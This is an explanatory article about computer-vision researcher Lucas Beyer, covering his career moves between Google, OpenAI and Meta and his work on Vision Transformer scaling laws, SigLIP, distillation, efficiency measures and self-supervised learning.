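# Lucas Beyer on scaling, training practice and AI progress

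## Who is Lucas Beyer, and where does he state his views?

Lucas Beyer is a Belgian researcher in computer vision, the branch of AI that gets computers to interpret images. He has spent most of his career in Zürich, and he posts on X as @giffmana. He and colleagues at Google developed the Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image much as a language model processes a sentence. He also co-authored SigLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and PaliGemma, a small model that takes an image and a question and answers in text. He joined OpenAI in late 2024 and moved to Meta in mid-2025.

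### Career

Beyer came to image models through robotics. He took his doctorate at RWTH Aachen University in Germany, on deep learning for the perception of mobile robots, with an emphasis on using few hand-made labels. In a third-party copy of his homepage, Beyer lists two robot projects from 2014 to 2017: STRANDS, a service robot for security and elderly care, and SPENCER, a robot that had to find its way around airports. Labelling robot data by hand is slow, and one benefit of pretraining, which he went on to study at Google, is that it reduces the need for such labels.

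He wrote up his thesis in early 2018 and joined Google Brain in Zürich the same year. Until about 2020 he worked on pretraining and on the design of vision models. From about 2021 to 2024 he co-led research on multimodal systems (ones that combine images with text), first at Google Brain and then at Google DeepMind, which Brain became part of in 2023. He gives these dates himself and marks most of them as approximate.

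In December 2024 OpenAI hired Beyer and two long-standing collaborators, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, and the three set up its Zürich office. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI hires three Google DeepMind researchers for multimodal AI work* that the office's first task was multimodal research. OpenAI already had offices in Dublin, London, Paris and Brussels, but heise online described them in *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland* as less concerned with developing new technology. It also said that nobody outside OpenAI knew which part of the work would go to Switzerland.

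The three stayed at OpenAI for about half a year. On June 26, 2025, Beyer announced on X that they were leaving for Meta, as Gerut (2025) reported in *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water on $100 million Meta signing bonus*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted them for his "superintelligence" effort, and an OpenAI spokeswoman confirmed that they had left, according to OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers*. Beyer said he would remain in Zürich.

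The move drew attention mostly because of money. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just said on his brother's podcast that Meta was offering "a lot of people on our team" signing bonuses of $100 million. NDTV's *Did Meta Offer $100m Signing Bonus* quotes Beyer's reply: "No, we did not get 100M sign-on, that's fake news." This is a first-hand denial, but it is narrower than some of the headlines. It covers only a signing bonus of that size for Beyer and two colleagues, not what Meta did pay them or what it offered anyone else. Altman had not tied the figure to these hires, as The Decoder (2025) pointed out. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, reportedly told staff that Meta had made some very high offers, but only to a small group of leaders and not as simple cash bonuses. Beyer could therefore be right about his own case even if Altman's claim was partly true.

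Meta is the most recent employer documented in this coverage, which dates from June 2025. The coverage doesn't give his title there or establish whether he still held the post in late 2026. The biographies on the copied homepage and his Bluesky account are older and still list him at OpenAI.

The dates of Beyer's posts matter because his employer has changed. A remark about OpenAI's models would have come from a competitor at Google in 2023, from an OpenAI employee in January 2025, and presumably from a competitor at Meta in late 2025. His employer doesn't make a remark false, but it affects how much to read into his praise or silence.

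### Papers, notes, lectures and posts

Beyer has co-authored more than fifty papers. They are the best evidence for his beliefs about how models behave, because papers have to include the conditions under which a result held. In one listed on his Google Research page, he and his co-authors trained a plain ViT on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. After 90 passes through the data, which took under seven hours on a type of Google hardware specified in the paper, the model classified more than 76% of images correctly. Another team can repeat the experiment to check the result, although for the largest models this requires a very large budget.

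Papers are weaker evidence of what Beyer personally thinks, because coauthors share the findings. The original ViT paper has twelve authors, and readers can't tell which of them wrote a given sentence or who argued against it.

Beyer's website is a better place to find his own opinions. He sorts his writing there into "articles", which are long pieces meant to teach, and "snips", which fit on roughly one screen and give the solution to a problem he ran into. Some snips are more like commentary, including one on residual connections, the shortcuts that let information skip a layer of a network. When he announced it on Bluesky, he said he "couldn't resist" adding his usual warning that results at small and medium scale differ from results at large scale. The word "usual" marks the warning as a settled view. Still, no co-author or referee has to agree with a snip before he posts it, and one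 screen leaves little room for an experiment, so readers get an experienced practitioner's conclusions but have to look elsewhere for the measurements.

As evidence of his views, his lectures fall between the papers and the notes. He teaches about transformers and multimodal models, and keeps a public list of his talks. Lecturers spend much of their time on other people's work and simplify it, so a slide can be good evidence of how Beyer explains a subject, but not that he discovered any of it. But when he recommends one practice over another, he is giving his own view.

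Beyer also posts on X, where he is quickest and least guarded. His posts from the week of his move to Meta range from factual claims to banter. His denial of the bonus was a factual claim about something he knew first-hand. In the same discussion, someone speculated that Altman had made up the $100 million so that anyone with a real offer would feel lowballed, and Gerut reported that Beyer replied, "Yes, it was a brilliant move, gotta give him that." That reply is not good evidence of Altman's motives, because Beyer had no special knowledge of them and his tone was playful.

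For a while he also posted on Bluesky, but by early 2025 he remarked there that he no longer used it much ("Not sure why, vibes"). In December 2024, shortly after he joined OpenAI, he reposted someone else's excited message about the test scores of the company's o3 model. The message included a jibe at people who say that progress is over or that language models cannot reason, and ended with "I love my job." The repost suggests that Beyer found the message worth reading and perhaps that he agreed with it, but a reader who skims the page could easily quote the words as his.

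Beyer's posts sometimes include details that a paper leaves out. When he announced PaliGemma 2, the successor to PaliGemma, he wrote that two colleagues, André and Michael, had done much more of the work on this version than he and his closest collaborators had, which an author list rarely shows. In the same post, he promised "Crazy new sota tasks!" ("sota" means state of the art, the best result so far), a claim best checked against the paper.

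Counting his posts would only partly solve these problems. If an automatic classifier sorted 200 of them by topic and tone, the tally could give a rough idea of what he spends his time on, but it would measure tone poorly because classifiers tend to take dry jokes literally. Even if the 200 posts were a random sample of everything he writes, the figure for a topic that took up half of them would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. His latest 200 posts would also lean towards whatever people were arguing about at the time.

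### The basic terms

A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Modern networks have millions or billions of them. Training means repeatedly running examples through the formula, measuring how wrong the output is, and nudging every parameter in the direction that reduces the error.

For most of the 2010s, the standard network for images was the convolutional network, or CNN, which applies small filters to an image. A filter might cover a square of three by three pixels in three colours, which takes 27 parameters, and respond strongly to a vertical edge, for example. The network slides the same filter across the whole image, so an edge detector learned in one part works in every other part. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they respond to larger and more complicated shapes. The design assumes that relationships between nearby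 pixels matter first and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. These assumptions are sensible for photographs, and the network doesn't have to learn them because they are built in.

A ViT drops most of this. It uses the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which works on a sequence of tokens. Language models use words or pieces of words as tokens, while a ViT uses patches of the image. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, the paper that introduced the model, is named after its patches of 16 by 16 pixels. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels yields 14 rows of 14 patches, or 196 tokens. Each patch holds 768 numbers (three colour values for each of 256 pixels). The model turns these into a token, adds information about the patch's position, and then treats the picture as a sequence.

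The central step in a transformer is attention, where every token gathers information from every other token and gives more weight to the ones that seem relevant. The first layer can therefore connect an image patch in the top left corner to one in the bottom right, while a CNN would need many layers to do so.

The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of tokens. With 196 tokens, there are about 38,000 pairs to compare. If every pixel were its own token, there would be about 50,000 tokens and 2.5 billion pairs, which is why a ViT cuts the image into patches. Halving the side of each patch gives four times as many tokens and sixteen times as many pairs.

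Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from broad data, labelled or not, before anyone adapts it to a particular job. In *Lecture 16* of their Stanford course, Fei-Fei, Adeli and colleagues (2026) describe it more narrowly, as training on a task that needs no human labels. Language models are usually pretrained this way, by predicting the next piece of text. Vision models have often been pretrained with labels, and Beyer and his co-authors used labelled images to pretrain the first ViTs.

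Fine-tuning is further training, after pretraining, on a smaller set of examples for one task or kind of behaviour. *Three things everyone should know*, a paper on vision transformers, describes pretraining followed by fine-tuning as common practice when images for the target task are scarce. A hypothetical hospital with two thousand labelled scans would get poor results from training a large network from scratch, but it could fine-tune one already trained on millions of ordinary photographs. Fine-tuning can also adapt a model to higher-resolution images than it first learned from. Practitioners typically train at a lower resolution than they use in the end because that saves computation.

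A pretrained model can also be used without fine-tuning. Researchers often leave its parameters unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output, as Beyer and his colleagues often did when they tested a ViT with 22 billion parameters. They can also skip the extra training, which is called zero-shot use. For example, a model that has learned to match images with captions can sort photographs of animals by whether the caption "a dog" or "a cat" fits each one better. Fine-tuning and these two methods can rank the same two models differently, so readers need to know which method produced a score to interpret it.

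Fine-tuning affects how a language model behaves as well as what it can do. Developers train the model on examples of the answers they want, which can include refusals. Beyer wrote one of his short notes about this after someone noticed that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek would not answer any question about Xi Jinping, including whether he exists.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model using scores, so nobody has to supply the right answer. The model produces an output, a person, a program or another model scores it, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In the simplest version, the change to the parameters $\theta$ is proportional to $(r-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $x$ is the input, $y$ is the output the model produced, $r$ is its score, and $b$ is a baseline such as the average score. The gradient term is the direction of parameter change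 that makes that output more probable. The parameters move in that direction if the output scored above the baseline, and in the opposite direction if it scored below. RL is useful when judging an answer is easier than writing a perfect one, as with a caption or a piece of code. The model learns whatever the score rewards, whether or not its developers intended it.

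## What did his experiments find about scale?

Between 2019 and 2024, Beyer and his colleagues at Google repeatedly studied what an image model gains from being larger. They found that a larger model helps only when it is also trained on more data and for longer, and that each further increase in scale then helps less. Many of their scores were records at the time but have since been beaten, and later work has revised some of their conclusions.

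### Size, data and patience

The work began with CNNs. In *Big Transfer (BiT)*, Kolesnikov, Beyer and colleagues (2019) pretrained ResNets, a standard family of CNNs, on three labelled collections of 1.28 million, 14.2 million and about 300 million images. The smallest is the usual ImageNet set. The largest, JFT-300M, is private to Google. Software labelled its images, and about a fifth of the labels are unreliable.

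The smallest network gained nothing from the 300 million images, because it lacked the capacity to learn more from them, and it could even do worse than the same network pretrained on 14.2 million. Anyone who had tested only that network would have concluded that more data doesn't help. Larger networks improved a great deal on the same images, and the largest, with 928 million parameters, reached 87.5% on ImageNet after fine-tuning. Extra size brought little on the 1.28 million images, though, because a large network starts to memorise the images when it has so few.

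Training length was easy to get wrong. The usual ImageNet schedule trains a network on about 100 million images, counting repeats. When the team used the same schedule on the larger collection of 14.2 million images, the model performed worse than one trained on ImageNet alone. The larger collection helped only when they trained three or ten times longer. On JFT-300M, one large ResNet seemed to make no progress for eight GPU-weeks (one GPU-week is one graphics processor running for a week), but its improvement over eight GPU-months was obvious. Lowering the learning rate early, a natural response to an apparent plateau, produced a significantly worse model. On his homepage, Beyer sums up the lesson as scaling "diagonally".

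Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, then tested the ViT, which lacks a CNN's built-in assumptions (its "inductive bias") and so depends even more on data. Trained on ImageNet alone without strong measures against memorising, ViTs scored a few percentage points below ResNets of comparable size. The team also pretrained both kinds of model on random subsets of JFT-300M. With 9 million images, a ViT did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute, but with 90 million or more it did better. They concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

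The largest ViT reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet after about 2,500 TPUv3 core-days of pretraining (a core-day is one core of a Google AI chip running for a day). The best Big Transfer model reached 87.54% after 9,900. This comparison somewhat overstates the ViT's advantage, because the two models also differed in training schedule and other settings. In a controlled comparison, Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that ViTs needed two to four times less computation than ResNets to reach the same performance.

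The 90 million figure is specific to one set of training settings and the CNNs of 2020, and CNNs improved afterwards. In the AI Engineer talk *How Transformers Finally Ate Vision* (2026), Isaac Robinson describes how ConvNeXt, a CNN that borrows ideas from transformers, beat the plain ViT on the standard ImageNet comparison. He argues that the ViT eventually won because of massive pretraining and because it could use fast software written for language models. His point about pretraining is close to what the 2020 experiments suggested.

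### The scaling law of 2021

Dosovitskiy and colleagues had seen no sign of ViTs levelling off. A year later, in *Scaling Vision Transformers* (Zhai, Kolesnikov and colleagues, 2021), Beyer and three co-authors scaled them far enough to see it. They trained models with 5 million to 2 billion parameters on up to 3 billion images, using anywhere from less than one core-day to more than 10,000. The images came from JFT-3B, a larger version of Google's private collection, from which the team had removed 927,000 near-duplicates of test images. They scored each model by fine-tuning it on ImageNet and by a "ten-shot" test, in which they froze the model and fitted a simple classifier to ten images per class.

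The pattern from Big Transfer appeared again. A ViT with 303 million parameters, pretrained on 30 million images, peaked at 72.2% in the ten-shot test and then fell to 67.2% as training continued. With 3 billion images, it reached 81.5%. The extra data made little difference to a tiny ViT with 5.5 million parameters, which ended at 51.6% with 30 million images and 52.1% with 3 billion.

For the best model at each level of compute, the team fitted this curve:

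$$E = a(C+d)^{-b} + c$$

$E$ is the error rate and $C$ is the training compute in core-days. The constant $c$ is the error that remains no matter how much compute is added. The rest of the error is reducible. Its size is scaled by $a$, and it shrinks faster when $b$ is larger. The constant $d$ flattens the curve at low compute, because an almost untrained model still gets a few answers right by guessing. The curve therefore saturates at both ends. In between, it follows a plain power law, which held for over two orders of magnitude of compute.

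In the conference version of *Scaling Vision Transformers*, the fit for fine-tuned models is $E = 0.09 + 0.26(C+0.01)^{-0.35}$. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the reducible part by $10^{-0.35}$, or about 0.45, and leaves the 9% floor alone:

| Compute (core-days) | Reducible error | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.2% | 9% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 | 2.3% | 9% | 11.3% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9% | 10.0% |

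The first tenfold increase in compute removes 2.9 percentage points of error and the second removes 1.3, although each cuts the remaining reducible error by 55%. A third would remove about 0.6 points and require 90,000 more core-days.

The formula is reliable only within the range the team measured. At zero compute, the fine-tuning fit gives an error of about 139%, which is impossible. The error floor, $c$, depends on the pretraining data. In the ten-shot test it was 12% with the private images, but 24% when the team repeated the study on a public collection with at most 13 million images. So ImageNet alone doesn't determine $c$, though mistakes in its labels probably contribute. *Reproducible Scaling Laws for Contrastive Language Image Learning* (2023) later reported power laws for models trained on up to two billion public image-caption pairs, so the general pattern doesn't depend on Google's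 private data.

The best-known result is that larger models need to process fewer images to reach the same accuracy. In the ten-shot test, the tiny ViT needed nearly 100 times more images than the 303-million-parameter one. After fine-tuning, the factor was about 20. Zhai and colleagues concluded that, with enough data, it is better to train a larger model for fewer steps.

The larger model uses about 49 times as much computation per image, which offsets much or all of the saving from needing fewer images. With 100 times fewer images, it uses roughly half as much computation in total as the smaller model, but with only 20 times fewer, it uses about two and a half times as much.

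The largest model, ViT-G, had nearly 2 billion parameters and set an ImageNet record of 90.45%, narrowly beating the previous best of 90.2%. The earlier model stayed slightly ahead on a corrected set of ImageNet labels. On ObjectNet, which shows objects in unusual positions and settings, ViT-G scored about 2 points below CLIP, OpenAI's image-caption model, which had no fine-tuning on ImageNet. ViT-G reached 69.52% on ImageNet with one labelled image per class and 84.86% with ten. With ten, it beat a model about half its size by only 0.4 points, a sign that the gains from scale were flattening.

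In 2023, Google trained a ViT with 22 billion parameters, while Beyer and his co-authors worked on getting more from a much smaller one in *Getting ViT in Shape* (2023). The 2021 team had enlarged every dimension of the network by similar amounts, up to what fitted in memory. *Getting ViT in Shape* instead chose the proportions by fitting separate scaling laws to the width, the depth and the size of the layers between attention steps. The resulting model had about 400 million parameters and performed nearly as well as ViT-G with less than half the compute to run, which suggests that better proportions could provide part of the benefit that had seemed to come from size.

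### From labels to captions

The images in JFT-3B are sorted into about 30,000 fixed categories. The text that people put next to pictures on the web is a looser kind of label, and CLIP showed in 2021 that a model could learn from it. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) introduced SigLIP, which trains this kind of model with a sigmoid loss.

A batch might contain three captioned images, of a dog, a bus and a bowl of soup. One network turns each image into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each caption. Comparing every image with every caption gives a three-by-three grid of similarity scores $s_{ij}$, with the scores for the true pairs on the diagonal.

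CLIP treats the grid as six multiple-choice questions that ask which caption fits each image and which image fits each caption. For image $i$, the softmax function gives caption $j$ the probability $e^{s_{ij}}/\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$. If the dog picture scores 4 with its own caption, 2 with the bus caption and 1 with the soup caption, the right caption gets 84%. If the soup score rises to 4, the right caption drops to 47% even though its own score hasn't changed, because the probabilities must add up to 100%.

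SigLIP asks nine yes-or-no questions, one for each square of the grid. The right answers are three times yes and six times no. The probability it assigns to the right answer is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(s_{ij}+b)}}$$

where $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a true pair and −1 otherwise, and $b$ is an adjustable bias. A higher soup score now affects only the question about the dog picture and the soup caption. The bias matters because nearly all the answers are no: a batch of 32,768 pairs has over a billion squares, and only one in 32,768 is a yes. The team started $b$ at −10, so that the model begins by answering no to almost everything and doesn't waste its first steps learning to. Both methods share a flaw, which is that two dog pictures in one batch count as mismatched with each other's captions even if either would fit.

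Because each square is independent of the others, the chips in a cluster can work through the grid without holding all of it at once. On four chips, a SigLIP model could fit a batch of 4,096 pairs, while the CLIP version could fit 2,048. Using less memory let the team test the common belief that this kind of training always benefits from bigger batches. They tried batches of up to one million pairs, and the gains mostly stopped at about 32,000. SigLIP did best at that size, while softmax needed 98,000 to reach its best result and still didn't beat SigLIP. Both were worse at 307,000. In a version trained on over 100 languages, raising the batch size from 32,000 to 240,000 lowered the average score for finding the right image from 34.9% to 32.7%.

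These comparisons held the total number of examples fixed, so a bigger batch meant fewer updates to the model. Zhai and colleagues found that a batch of 262,000 clearly beat one of 8,000 when the training run was long enough. Meta has since trained a model called Perception Encoder on 86 billion examples with batches of 131,000. A batch of 32,000 is a good default for runs of the length tested, and longer runs may justify a bigger one.

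They also froze an existing image model and trained only the text side. This took two days on four chips and reached 84.5% on ImageNet without any ImageNet training. Training both sides from scratch took five days on 32 chips and reached 73.4%. Training only the text side took less compute because it reused an image model from the 2021 scaling study, which had already used a large amount of compute to train it.

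PaliGemma (2024) connects SigLIP to Gemma, a small Google language model. SigLIP turns a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 tokens, and a simple layer converts these to the format of Gemma's word tokens. Gemma then processes them, followed by the question, and generates an answer. For PaliGemma 2, later that year, Beyer and his co-authors separately varied the size of the language model (2, 9 or 27 billion parameters) and the resolution of the pictures (224, 448 or 896 pixels wide). Reading documents and charts improved mainly with resolution, because small print is unreadable in a small picture. Multilingual captioning and reasoning about diagrams gained more from a larger language model, though going from 9 to 27 billion parameters often helped little.

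### Is self-supervised learning "kinda doomed"?

All these models learned from labels or captions. Self-supervised learning uses neither, and Beyer dismisses it on his homepage in his summary of a 2019 paper he co-authored: "Self Supervised Learning alone is kinda doomed. Everything is too brittle." Self-supervised methods at that time trained models on tasks such as restoring colours or working out how two patches of a picture fit together. The ViT paper included a small test of self-supervised learning in 2020. A ViT pretrained by filling in hidden patches reached 79.9% on ImageNet, 2 points better than with no pretraining but 4 points behind pretraining with labels.

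Later comparisons were confounded because image-caption models had usually trained on billions of web pictures, and self-supervised models on far fewer, tidier images. *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) removed most of this confound by training both kinds of model on the same two billion web images, CLIP models with the captions and self-supervised models without them. The self-supervised method, DINOv2, teaches a model to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture. Models of both kinds ranged from 1 to 7 billion parameters. The team froze each one, attached it to the same language model, and tested the pair on 16 sets of questions about images.

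At 2 billion parameters, CLIP averaged 53.0% and the self-supervised models 50.8%. CLIP largely stopped improving after 3 billion, while the self-supervised models kept improving and passed it on average from 5 billion. A second self-supervised method, which fills in hidden parts of a picture, also improved with size. When the team trained self-supervised models on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, larger ones did no better, so a researcher working at that scale in 2019 would have had little reason for optimism.

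The biggest weakness of the self-supervised models was reading text and charts, where the 2-billion-parameter version scored 26.8% against CLIP's 36.1%. Fan and colleagues retrained it on only the 1.3% of images that showed charts, tables or documents, and its score rose to 40.4%. This second result is weaker evidence against Beyer than the first, because the team used a vision-language model to pick the images, so the training still relied on language indirectly, and they didn't give CLIP the same filtered set. The original two billion images also came from a collection that its curators had selected using captions.

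Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DINOv3*, went further with a self-supervised model of 7 billion parameters. They froze it and trained only the parts they added for each task. It scored 66.1 on COCO, a standard test of finding objects, and 63.0 on ADE20k, a test of assigning a category to every pixel. Both were the best results reported so far, ahead of systems fine-tuned for those tasks. On whole-image tasks, it performed about as well as the descendants of CLIP. Its advantage is therefore in identifying what is where in an image, which captions seldom describe in detail.

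The complaint about brittleness has held up better than the prediction. Siméoni and colleagues report that in models above about 300 million parameters, descriptions of individual image patches get worse during long training runs, so scaling up the previous method would have failed. Their remedy, Gram anchoring, records how similar each patch is to every other patch at an earlier stage of training and keeps the model close to that pattern. They also had to select the training images carefully, and they mixed in some ImageNet pictures.

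If "doomed" meant that self-supervised models would never match models trained on labels or captions, the results of 2025 and 2026 refute the claim. But the word "alone" allows a narrower reading that is easier to defend, that self-supervised learning needs to be combined with labels or captions. Another of Beyer's early papers combined it with a small number of labels and got record results. SigLIP 2, which he co-authored in early 2025, adds self-supervised objectives to the matching of images and captions. DINOv3 also combines the two, but it had to be aligned with text after self-supervised pretraining before it could match pictures to words. Both challenges came from researchers at Meta, Beyer's employer from mid-2025, and he doesn't appear to have answered either in print.

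## How does he think models should be trained and compared?

Much of Beyer's advice is about experiments with clear but wrong results, because the run was too short or the researcher measured the wrong thing. He often warns that findings at small and medium scale may not hold at large scale, and this warning also applies to his own 2019 conclusion about self-supervised learning.

### Small experiments and residual connections

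He attached the warning to a note on residual connections in December 2024. Beyer explained on Bluesky that a post by the X user @cloneofsimo had prompted him to write up "some lore about residuals, ResNets, and Transformers". ResNets are named after residual connections, and standard transformers have them too.

An ordinary layer replaces its input $x$ with some function $f(x)$. A layer with a residual connection adds the two:

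$$y = x + f(x)$$

The layer then only has to learn a correction to its input. The connection also makes deep networks easier to train. Training works backwards from the error at the output, and the signal used to update each layer is multiplied by the derivative of every layer it passes through. If each derivative is 0.9, 59% of the signal is left after 5 layers but only 0.5% after 50, so the earliest layers barely learn. With a residual connection, each derivative becomes $1+f'(x)$, and the 1 lets the signal pass back directly.

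Real networks are messier, but the example shows how a small test can miss something important. Anyone who compared the two designs with 5 layers could easily have decided that the connection wasn't worth having. The blog essay *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026) treats this as the general pattern. It says that residual connections allow depth, attention allows long sequences, and the main aim of architecture research is to remove such bottlenecks. It adds that removing a bottleneck often helps small models too, so small tests can still be useful.

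Depth caused problems again in vision transformers, even with residual connections. *Going deeper with Image Transformers* (Touvron, Cord and colleagues, 2021) introduced two design changes, after which accuracy no longer levelled off early as layers were added. One multiplies what each block adds by a learned factor that starts close to zero.

A short training run can also make the worse setting look better. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021), which Beyer co-led, gives an example from the Big Transfer experiments involving weight decay, which keeps a network's parameters small. With less weight decay, a large ResNet learned faster at first but finished with lower accuracy.

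### Patient and consistent distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Beyer and his co-authors studied it because practitioners seldom use the largest models. Google had put five Big Transfer networks online, and people downloaded the smallest, a ResNet-50, far more than the others. When their paper came out in June 2021, Beyer (2021) introduced it on X with "So you think you know distillation; it's easy, right?" and wrote that he and his colleagues had thought so too before changing their minds.

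For each picture the teacher gives a probability to every category, perhaps 70% to one breed of dog and 20% to a similar one. Training then reduces the gap between the teacher's probabilities $p_t$ and the student's $p_s$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_s) = \sum_i p_{t,i}\,\log\frac{p_{t,i}}{p_{s,i}}$$

The sum runs over all categories and is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. True labels don't appear in it at all.

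Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge distillation*, found that distillation depends on details people tend to treat as unimportant. One is which part of the picture the teacher and student models each receive. Training normally uses random crops, and a common way to save compute is to run the teacher once per picture and store its answers. But if the teacher received a whole photograph of a dog on a sofa and the student's crop contains only the sofa, the student has to answer "dog" to a picture of a sofa, which it can only do by memorising. If both receive the sofa crop, the student learns to match the teacher's response to a sofa, which is a valid training target whatever the photograph's label is.

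By the same reasoning, the team could alter the pictures much more heavily, so it blended pairs of them in random proportions. A blend of a cat and a bus has no correct label, but the student can still copy the teacher's output for it. In an extreme test, a student trained only on pictures of food learned to classify 37 pet breeds with about 30% accuracy, compared with about 3% for guessing.

On 1,020 flower photographs, students with stored answers matched those answers more closely during training than the other students did, but did worse on new pictures. Students that got the same crops as the teacher kept improving. On the four smaller collections, even runs of a million passes through the data did not cause overfitting.

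For ImageNet, the teacher was a Big Transfer ResNet with 83.0% accuracy that needs about ten times the computation of a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 student reached 80.3% after 300 passes through the data, 81.5% after 1,200, 82.2% after 4,800 and 82.3% after 9,600. The longest run processed 12 billion images, counting repeats, and gained little more than a tenth of a point over the run half its length. Averaging two teachers raised the student's accuracy to 82.8%, about two points above the best earlier ResNet-50. Most of the benefit came well before 9,600 passes, though even 1,200 is many times the usual schedule.

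Short runs gave the wrong ranking here too. When training was short, a student that started from pretrained weights was more than two points ahead of one trained from scratch. By 1,200 passes the two were level, and at 4,800 the student trained from scratch was slightly ahead. Blending images also looked like a mistake in short runs but became the best option in long ones.

Beyer and colleagues introduced no new component. To check whether the long schedule alone explained the result, they tried the same recipe with ordinary labels in place of a teacher, and it did much worse and began to overfit. They also found that training for longer partly makes up for a slow training algorithm. Shampoo, a more elaborate algorithm, achieved in 1,200 passes what the standard one, Adam, achieved in 4,800.

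The advice doesn't carry over cleanly to language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) discusses the contradiction and reports that, after training on a very large number of tokens, a student with the best-suited teacher ends up no better than a model trained on the same text without a teacher, and a student with a less suitable teacher ends up worse. Repetition probably explains the difference. The vision students saw the same pictures thousands of times, and with ordinary labels that much repetition leads to memorising. A teacher helps much less when there is plenty of fresh text.

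### Three measures of cost

A distilled ResNet-50 is attractive because it is cheap to run, but "cheap" has several meanings. Researchers usually report the number of parameters, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) or the running time, on the assumption that all three rise and fall together. Dehghani and colleagues showed how badly that can fail, using one ViT design with four patch sizes on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels:

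| Patch side (pixels) | Tokens | Parameters (millions) | Operations (billions) | Time per image (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 785 | 86.5 | 78.54 | 7.17 |
| 16 | 197 | 86.6 | 17.63 | 1.30 |
| 32 | 50 | 88.2 | 4.42 | 0.39 |
| 64 | 17 | 95.3 | 0.93 | 0.11 |

(The token counts include one extra token that the model uses for its answer.)

The model with 64-pixel patches has the most parameters of the four, yet it is about 65 times faster than the one with 8-pixel patches. Larger patches contain more numbers, so the layer that turns them into tokens needs more parameters, but the rest of the network has far fewer tokens to process. Larger patches also reduce accuracy. In *FlexiViT*, Beyer, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained a single ViT with randomly varying patch sizes, so that users can choose the trade-off between speed and accuracy afterwards. It scores 84.4% on ImageNet at 1.6 milliseconds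 per image, or 86.1% at 13 milliseconds.

Models can also rank differently by operations than by running time. EfficientNet is a family of CNNs that its designers found by automated search, with few operations as one of the goals. Swin is a family of transformers that restricts attention to small windows. In the comparison by Dehghani and colleagues, EfficientNets had the best accuracy for a given number of parameters or operations, while Swin had the best accuracy for a given running time, so researchers could truthfully call either one more efficient.

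Part of the explanation is that a chip can do many operations at once only if they don't have to wait for each other. The team compared a 48-layer ViT to a shallower, wider one with roughly as many parameters and operations. The deep one looked clearly better on those two measures, but its advantage disappeared when the team compared running time, because layers have to run one after another, while the work inside a wide layer can run in parallel.

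Matching two models on one measure doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. The Perceiver IO paper matched its general-purpose transformer with the language model BERT by number of operations, which meant shrinking BERT to 20 million parameters and 6 layers, against 425 million and 40 for Perceiver IO. Dehghani and colleagues are also suspicious of claims that a new method does almost as well as an old one with a fraction of the training compute, because nobody has tuned the old method for that smaller amount. With some tuning, the old method might do better than the new one.

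On his homepage, Beyer sums up the advice in one line: "Don't plot only one of #params, FLOPs, or wall-clock. Show all three!" Parameter counts and FLOPs are easy to report, but running time depends on the chip and the software. No team can test every combination, so Dehghani and colleagues also ask researchers to limit their claims to the set-up they measured.

### Are ViTs too slow for large images?

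Beyer's dispute with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was about this kind of question. LeCun had written on X that ViTs were "way too slow and inefficient" to handle high-resolution pictures and video in real time. But he also said that his own side used ViTs, according to the post as given in *efficient real time image architecture*, and he recommended a hybrid with convolutions in the early layers and attention in the later ones. Beyer replied in an article, which readers of the forum Hacker News debated in May 2025 under its title, *The Speed of VITs and CNNs* (2025). He was at OpenAI at the time and joined Meta soon afterwards.

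LeCun's worry has a sound basis in arithmetic. With 16-pixel patches, enlarging a square picture from 224 to 1,024 pixels a side raises the number of tokens from 196 to 4,096. This gives 21 times as many tokens and 437 times as many pairs of tokens to compare in attention. A CNN's computation grows only in proportion to the picture's area, so it rises 21-fold.

But comparing pairs is only part of what a ViT does. In each layer of a standard ViT with $N$ tokens, each of them a list of $d$ numbers, the steps that handle tokens one at a time take about $12Nd^2$ multiplications, and comparing and mixing the pairs takes about $2N^2d$. The ratio of pair work to the rest is therefore

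$$\frac{2N^2d}{12Nd^2} = \frac{N}{6d}$$

For a medium-sized ViT, $d$ is 768, and the ratio is 4% at 196 tokens and 89% at 4,096. The ViT's total work rises about 38-fold, against 21-fold for the CNN. Moving to the larger image therefore increases the ViT's work about 1.8 times as much as the CNN's, which is a real disadvantage but far smaller than one would expect from the figure of 437.

The measurements in *The Efficiency Misnomer* are consistent with this. Going from 197 tokens to 785, four times as many, multiplied the number of operations by 4.5, whereas purely quadratic growth would have multiplied it by 16. Running time grew by a factor of 5.5, somewhat more than the number of operations did.

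Beyer also argued that most tasks don't need large pictures. "You don't need very high resolution," he wrote, and he said 448 pixels a side was enough for text in photos, phone screens, diagrams and charts. One reader objected that his example chart was not legible at that size. Another pointed to Beyer's note under the chart, which said that it was unusually long, originally 800 by 1,556 pixels, and that 512 pixels were enough even there. His own work on PaliGemma 2 is slightly at odds with this argument, since resolution was the most important factor in reading documents and charts.

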